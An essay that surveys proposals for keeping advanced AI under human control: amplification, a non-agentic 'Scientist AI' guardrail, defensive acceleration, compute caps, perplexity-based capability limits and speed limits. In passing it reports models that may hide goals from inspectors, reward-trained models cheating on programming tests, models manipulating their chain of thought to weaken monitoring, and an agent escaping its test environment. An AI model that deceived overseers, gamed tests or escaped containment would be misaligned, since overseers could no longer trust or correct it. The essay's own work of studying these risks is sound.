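Suppose a mathematician can check ten pages of a proof in a day, and a first model learns to do the same. To check 100 pages, the mathematician gives ten pages to each of ten copies of the model and spends the day checking that the parts fit together. A second model learns to imitate this whole process, so it can check 100 pages by itself. With ten copies of the second model, the mathematician can check 1,000 pages. If this continues, the sixth model could check a million pages, although the mathematician never did more than a day's work on any proof.

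On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes describes an ideal in which a good answer is the one a person would give if they could ask copies of themselves sub-questions, those copies could ask further copies, and so on. An AI that reached this ideal would greatly extend the person's judgement. The person would not understand every step of its answers, but each step would meet a standard they had set.

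### Where the tree of questions breaks

Small errors build up. If each judgement in the example is right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, long proofs quickly become hopeless:

| Length of proof | Judgements needed | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | 1 | 99% |
| 100 pages | 11 | 90% |
| 1,000 pages | 111 | 33% |
| 10,000 pages | 1,111 | about 1 in 70,000 |

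Asking three copies each time and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.03% and raise the chance for 1,000 pages to 97%. That calculation assumes the copies make mistakes independently, which copies of one model are unlikely to do.

Checking a proof is also unusually easy to divide into parts. But Alpöge found his approach to the Riemann hypothesis by combining two very different ideas, and a helper who had seen only one of them could not have suggested it. In the 2018 experiments, the method learned to solve algorithmic problems that were easy to break down. *What is Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)?* notes that nobody knows whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks the same way.

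The training step may pose the greatest risk. Developers train the new model to match the assisted person's answers, but it could do so by reasoning quite differently, or while acquiring goals that the person doesn't have. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the assisted person also inspects the model regularly. But the assistants are copies of the model under inspection, so if it were hiding something, the person would be relying on those copies to help find it.

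Christiano wanted safe methods to perform about as well as unsafe ones, since otherwise competitors would use the unsafe ones. By 2026 his idea of dividing up the work had survived competition very well, but the most successful systems had not kept a person at the top, which was what made the system an extension of human judgement. DeepMind's Cogentic, for example, divides its work among many agents, but an AI coordinates them. Developers also train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct results, which can take a model beyond anything a person would have thought of.

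### An AI that predicts but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building AI that has no goals of its own. Their "Scientist AI" combines a world model, which produces theories to explain what people have observed, with a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If the training data contains the sentence "this drug is safe", the system should treat it as evidence that somebody wrote those words, and not simply as a fact about the drug or as something to imitate.

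The system would also keep several theories in mind. Suppose two theories explain the data on a chemical process equally well, but one implies a 1% chance of a serious accident and the other 60%. The Scientist AI should answer

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%.

A system that committed to the first theory would estimate 1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using these estimates as a guardrail for AI agents made by others. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if it was too high.

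However, a user could turn the predictor into an agent with a short program that queries it for the action most likely to make a million dollars, carries out the answer, reports what happened and repeats the process. The combined system would then have a goal, even though the Scientist AI itself still would not. The guardrail could block such questions, but anyone with their own copy of the software might remove it. The design therefore addresses the danger of an AI with its own aims much better than the danger of a person with bad aims, which would also require security and laws.

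A Scientist AI would also lack the advantages that have led companies to prefer agents to tools, so few companies would sell it in place of an agent. They are more likely to use it as a guardrail, which they could add without giving up their agents. If it blocked 1% of harmless actions, an agent that took 500 steps to finish a job would face about five needless interruptions. Many customers would accept that for a bank transfer, but perhaps not for a shopping list.

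### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses less on the design of AI than on the world it enters. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short mainly for "defensive acceleration". He argued that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters and vaccines against pandemics, or software that is easier to secure. He also gave a political reason, which is that people have less need of a powerful ruler to protect them where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland.

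Competition does little harm to this proposal, because a hospital can install better air filters without anyone else's agreement, and the filters don't make AI less capable. Computer security is harder, because an AI that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The bigger limitation is that defence protects people from attack but not from losing influence in other ways, as a translator does when customers switch to AI.

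Buterin has since proposed further measures in *d/acc* (2025) in case AI advances very quickly. He favoured making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that were not enough, governments could impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that shut them down unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The same permit would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one country's computers running while stopping another's.

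This is a clever answer to the fear that a rival will cheat, but it works only if nearly every country installs the chips. It would also delay developers for only a limited time. If they had been quadrupling their computing power each year, a 90% cut would return them to the level of about 20 months earlier, and a 99% cut to the level of about 40 months earlier. Researchers could keep finding more efficient methods in the meantime.

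### Keeping three abilities apart

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, wants a longer-lasting limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that AI becomes most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Aguirre would allow systems with only one or two of these traits. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins excels at a single task. His proposal partly resembles Drexler's collection of limited services, but Aguirre would have the law enforce the limits.

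Developers of systems with all three qualities would face the strictest liability. Governments would also limit developers to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running it. A computer working at the second limit would reach the first in about 116 days. Checking compliance with limits like these is fairly easy, and much easier than inspecting a model's goals, because large AI computers are expensive, use a lot of electricity and depend on chips from a few manufacturers.

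A fixed cap on training operations would become less effective over time, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. If the number needed to reach a given level fell by two-thirds each year, a model trained at the cap after three years would be as good as one that originally required 27 times the cap. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap. They would also have to decide what counts as general. Cogentic works only on mathematics, but it runs on a version of Gemini 4, a general model that could do many other jobs in a different harness.

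Aguirre's proposal would give up far more capability than a guardrail would, because AI companies now mostly sell general agents. He argues that countries should accept this for their own sake, since nobody gains power by winning a race to build something they can't control. Whether a government agrees depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. If it values winning at 100 points and losing control at minus 1,000, it would want to race as long as it put the chance of losing control below about 9%. And if it expected a rival to build the system anyway, holding back would not remove the danger, so each country's restraint depends on an agreement with the others.

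### Raising human intelligence first

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, and they think one of the better ways to use the extra time would be to make people more intelligent. More intelligent researchers might then work out how to build AI safely. This would be intelligence amplification in the most literal sense, because the extra understanding would be in people's own heads.

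The most developed proposal is to choose among embryos during fertility treatment. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the gain from picking the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. A couple's embryos differ genetically by a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is

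7.5 × 1.54 = 11.5 points.

Selecting the best of 100 embryos would gain 18.8 points, less than double the gain from selecting the best of ten. These figures assume that a genetic test predicts the differences perfectly. If its predictions correlated at only 0.3 with the true differences, the gain from ten embryos would be about 3.5 points.

Even a much larger gain would come slowly. A child born in 2028 will turn 25 in 2053, so the world would have to hold back superhuman AI for decades. That is a far greater sacrifice than the other proposals require, and one country's refusal could make it pointless. Gene editing in adults might be faster if somebody invented a safe way to do it. Brain implants don't yet help people think faster. Rich parents would probably benefit first, so Vinge's worry about a "sinister elite" applies here too. Some of the cleverer people might also use their ability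 to build dangerous AI sooner.

### What the companies promise

The companies building superhuman AI also say that it should extend people. Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) described Meta's plan to give everyone an AI that helps them achieve their own goals. He contrasted this with a future where a central superintelligence does all valuable work and people live on a share of its output. Brynjolfsson feared a similar outcome in "The Turing Trap". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that Microsoft wanted systems that always serve people, work within limits and mostly focus on particular fields.

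Suleyman's main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors working without reference books or colleagues solved about 20%. This could be wonderful for patients, but the system outperformed the doctors by itself, so the example shows little about how to keep doctors involved. An AI can therefore be humanist in Suleyman's sense and still automate people's work.

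The companies' specific safety commitments cover much less than these visions. Meta's February 2025 framework dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft's framework from the same month also covered highly autonomous AI. Neither company promised to measure whether its users keep setting their own goals or can still judge the results.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) similarly lists empowerment among OpenAI's aims and says users should be able to accomplish "increasingly valuable tasks" with its products. Someone who has an AI do the whole task would meet that standard. Altman also acknowledges that OpenAI might one day have to trade some empowerment for resilience, society's ability to withstand the risks of AI.

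OpenAI has, however, changed its October 2025 plan to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now expect AI to do a significant fraction of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers" by that date. They write that automating everything is not the future they want. They don't say how large the human share should be, so it would be hard to tell whether the company had kept to the new plan.

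On 29 September 2026, technology leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it includes independent audits and protections against AI accessing systems it shouldn't. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

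### A limit on AI's lead over people

Two months later, on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more ambitious proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow, but AI companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

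This proposal treats the size of the gap between people and AI as a danger even if the AI has no conflicting aims. It requires a way to measure the gap. Pachocki (2026) had recommended perplexity eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its "loss" is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose it gave the correct token 90% in one place, 50% in another and 10% in a third. Then

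loss = (0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303) ÷ 3 = 1.03,

perplexity = e^1.03 = 2.8.

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction. Predicting text well can require a lot of understanding, since a model can't be sure of the next line of a computer program without working out what the program is doing. Pachocki argues that the other methods developers use mostly draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

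OpenAI measures a model's loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. The test uses some of OpenAI's own code, which is kept out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and says that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses the standard formula, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose only from 37% to 47% between those two points. A limit based on loss would therefore have to be accurate to the second decimal place.

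Perplexity has no obvious human level, however. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were worse at this task than even small models of the time. By this measure AI overtook people years ago, so a limit set relative to human ability needs other evidence of what a given score means. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

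The term "human capabilities" is also ambiguous. If it includes what people can do with AI, each new model raises the limit for the next one by making people more capable. If it includes only what people can do unaided, those capabilities will grow very slowly, and the limit could stay in place for decades unless safety methods improved enough to justify raising it.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw serious drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score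 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

Mowshowitz found the same problem in OpenAI's data. Pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so such a limit would restrict more today.

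Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is a reasonable concern, since rewards for high scores taught some models to cheat on programming tests. Kaplan works for OpenAI's competitor, but his objection applies to any company's models. By Kaplan's own account, the limits Pachocki proposed would combine loss with other measurements.

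A company could also make its score look worse without making its model less capable. Suppose a program of 250 tokens gives a loss of 0.8 per token, or 200 in total. If the company changed how it divides text so that the same program had only 200 tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 1.0 per token and would appear to have fallen back to the level of GPT-3.5. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't compare the scores. A shared test with a fixed way of counting would fix much of this, if companies kept it out of their training data.

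Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. These are less precise than perplexity, but the first two bear more directly on whether AI is still extending human researchers or has started replacing them.

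### Limiting speed instead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

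Amodei acknowledged that 14 days is short. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 9% in two weeks. But the delay stops a new model from immediately working on its successor and gives people some time to study the model first. The delay is a small burden, so a company can adopt it alone. Reece observes that Amodei seems more worried about how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman about how far it gets ahead of people. A speed limit would still let AI get any distance ahead eventually, while a limit on its lead would allow a sudden jump up to that limit.

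### Who would enforce a limit?

OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Companies rely heavily on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki thinks this method is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more thinking without writing anything down. If monitoring gets worse as models improve, a limit applied honestly would stop companies quite soon, giving them a strong incentive to lower the standard for good monitoring instead.

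Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it and what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had already paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is why they want rules that apply to everyone.

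Kaplan's reply includes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, who could tell whether a company was reporting its scores honestly but could not make it stop. A law could, and perhaps an international body could too. Altman and Pachocki have called for one with the power to slow AI development if necessary. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the American president turned down such cooperation in the same week that he announced the voluntary accord. If American companies stopped at a limit and Chinese companies didn't, the limit would probably last only until the Chinese companies reached it, because Washington would then come under heavy pressure to raise it.
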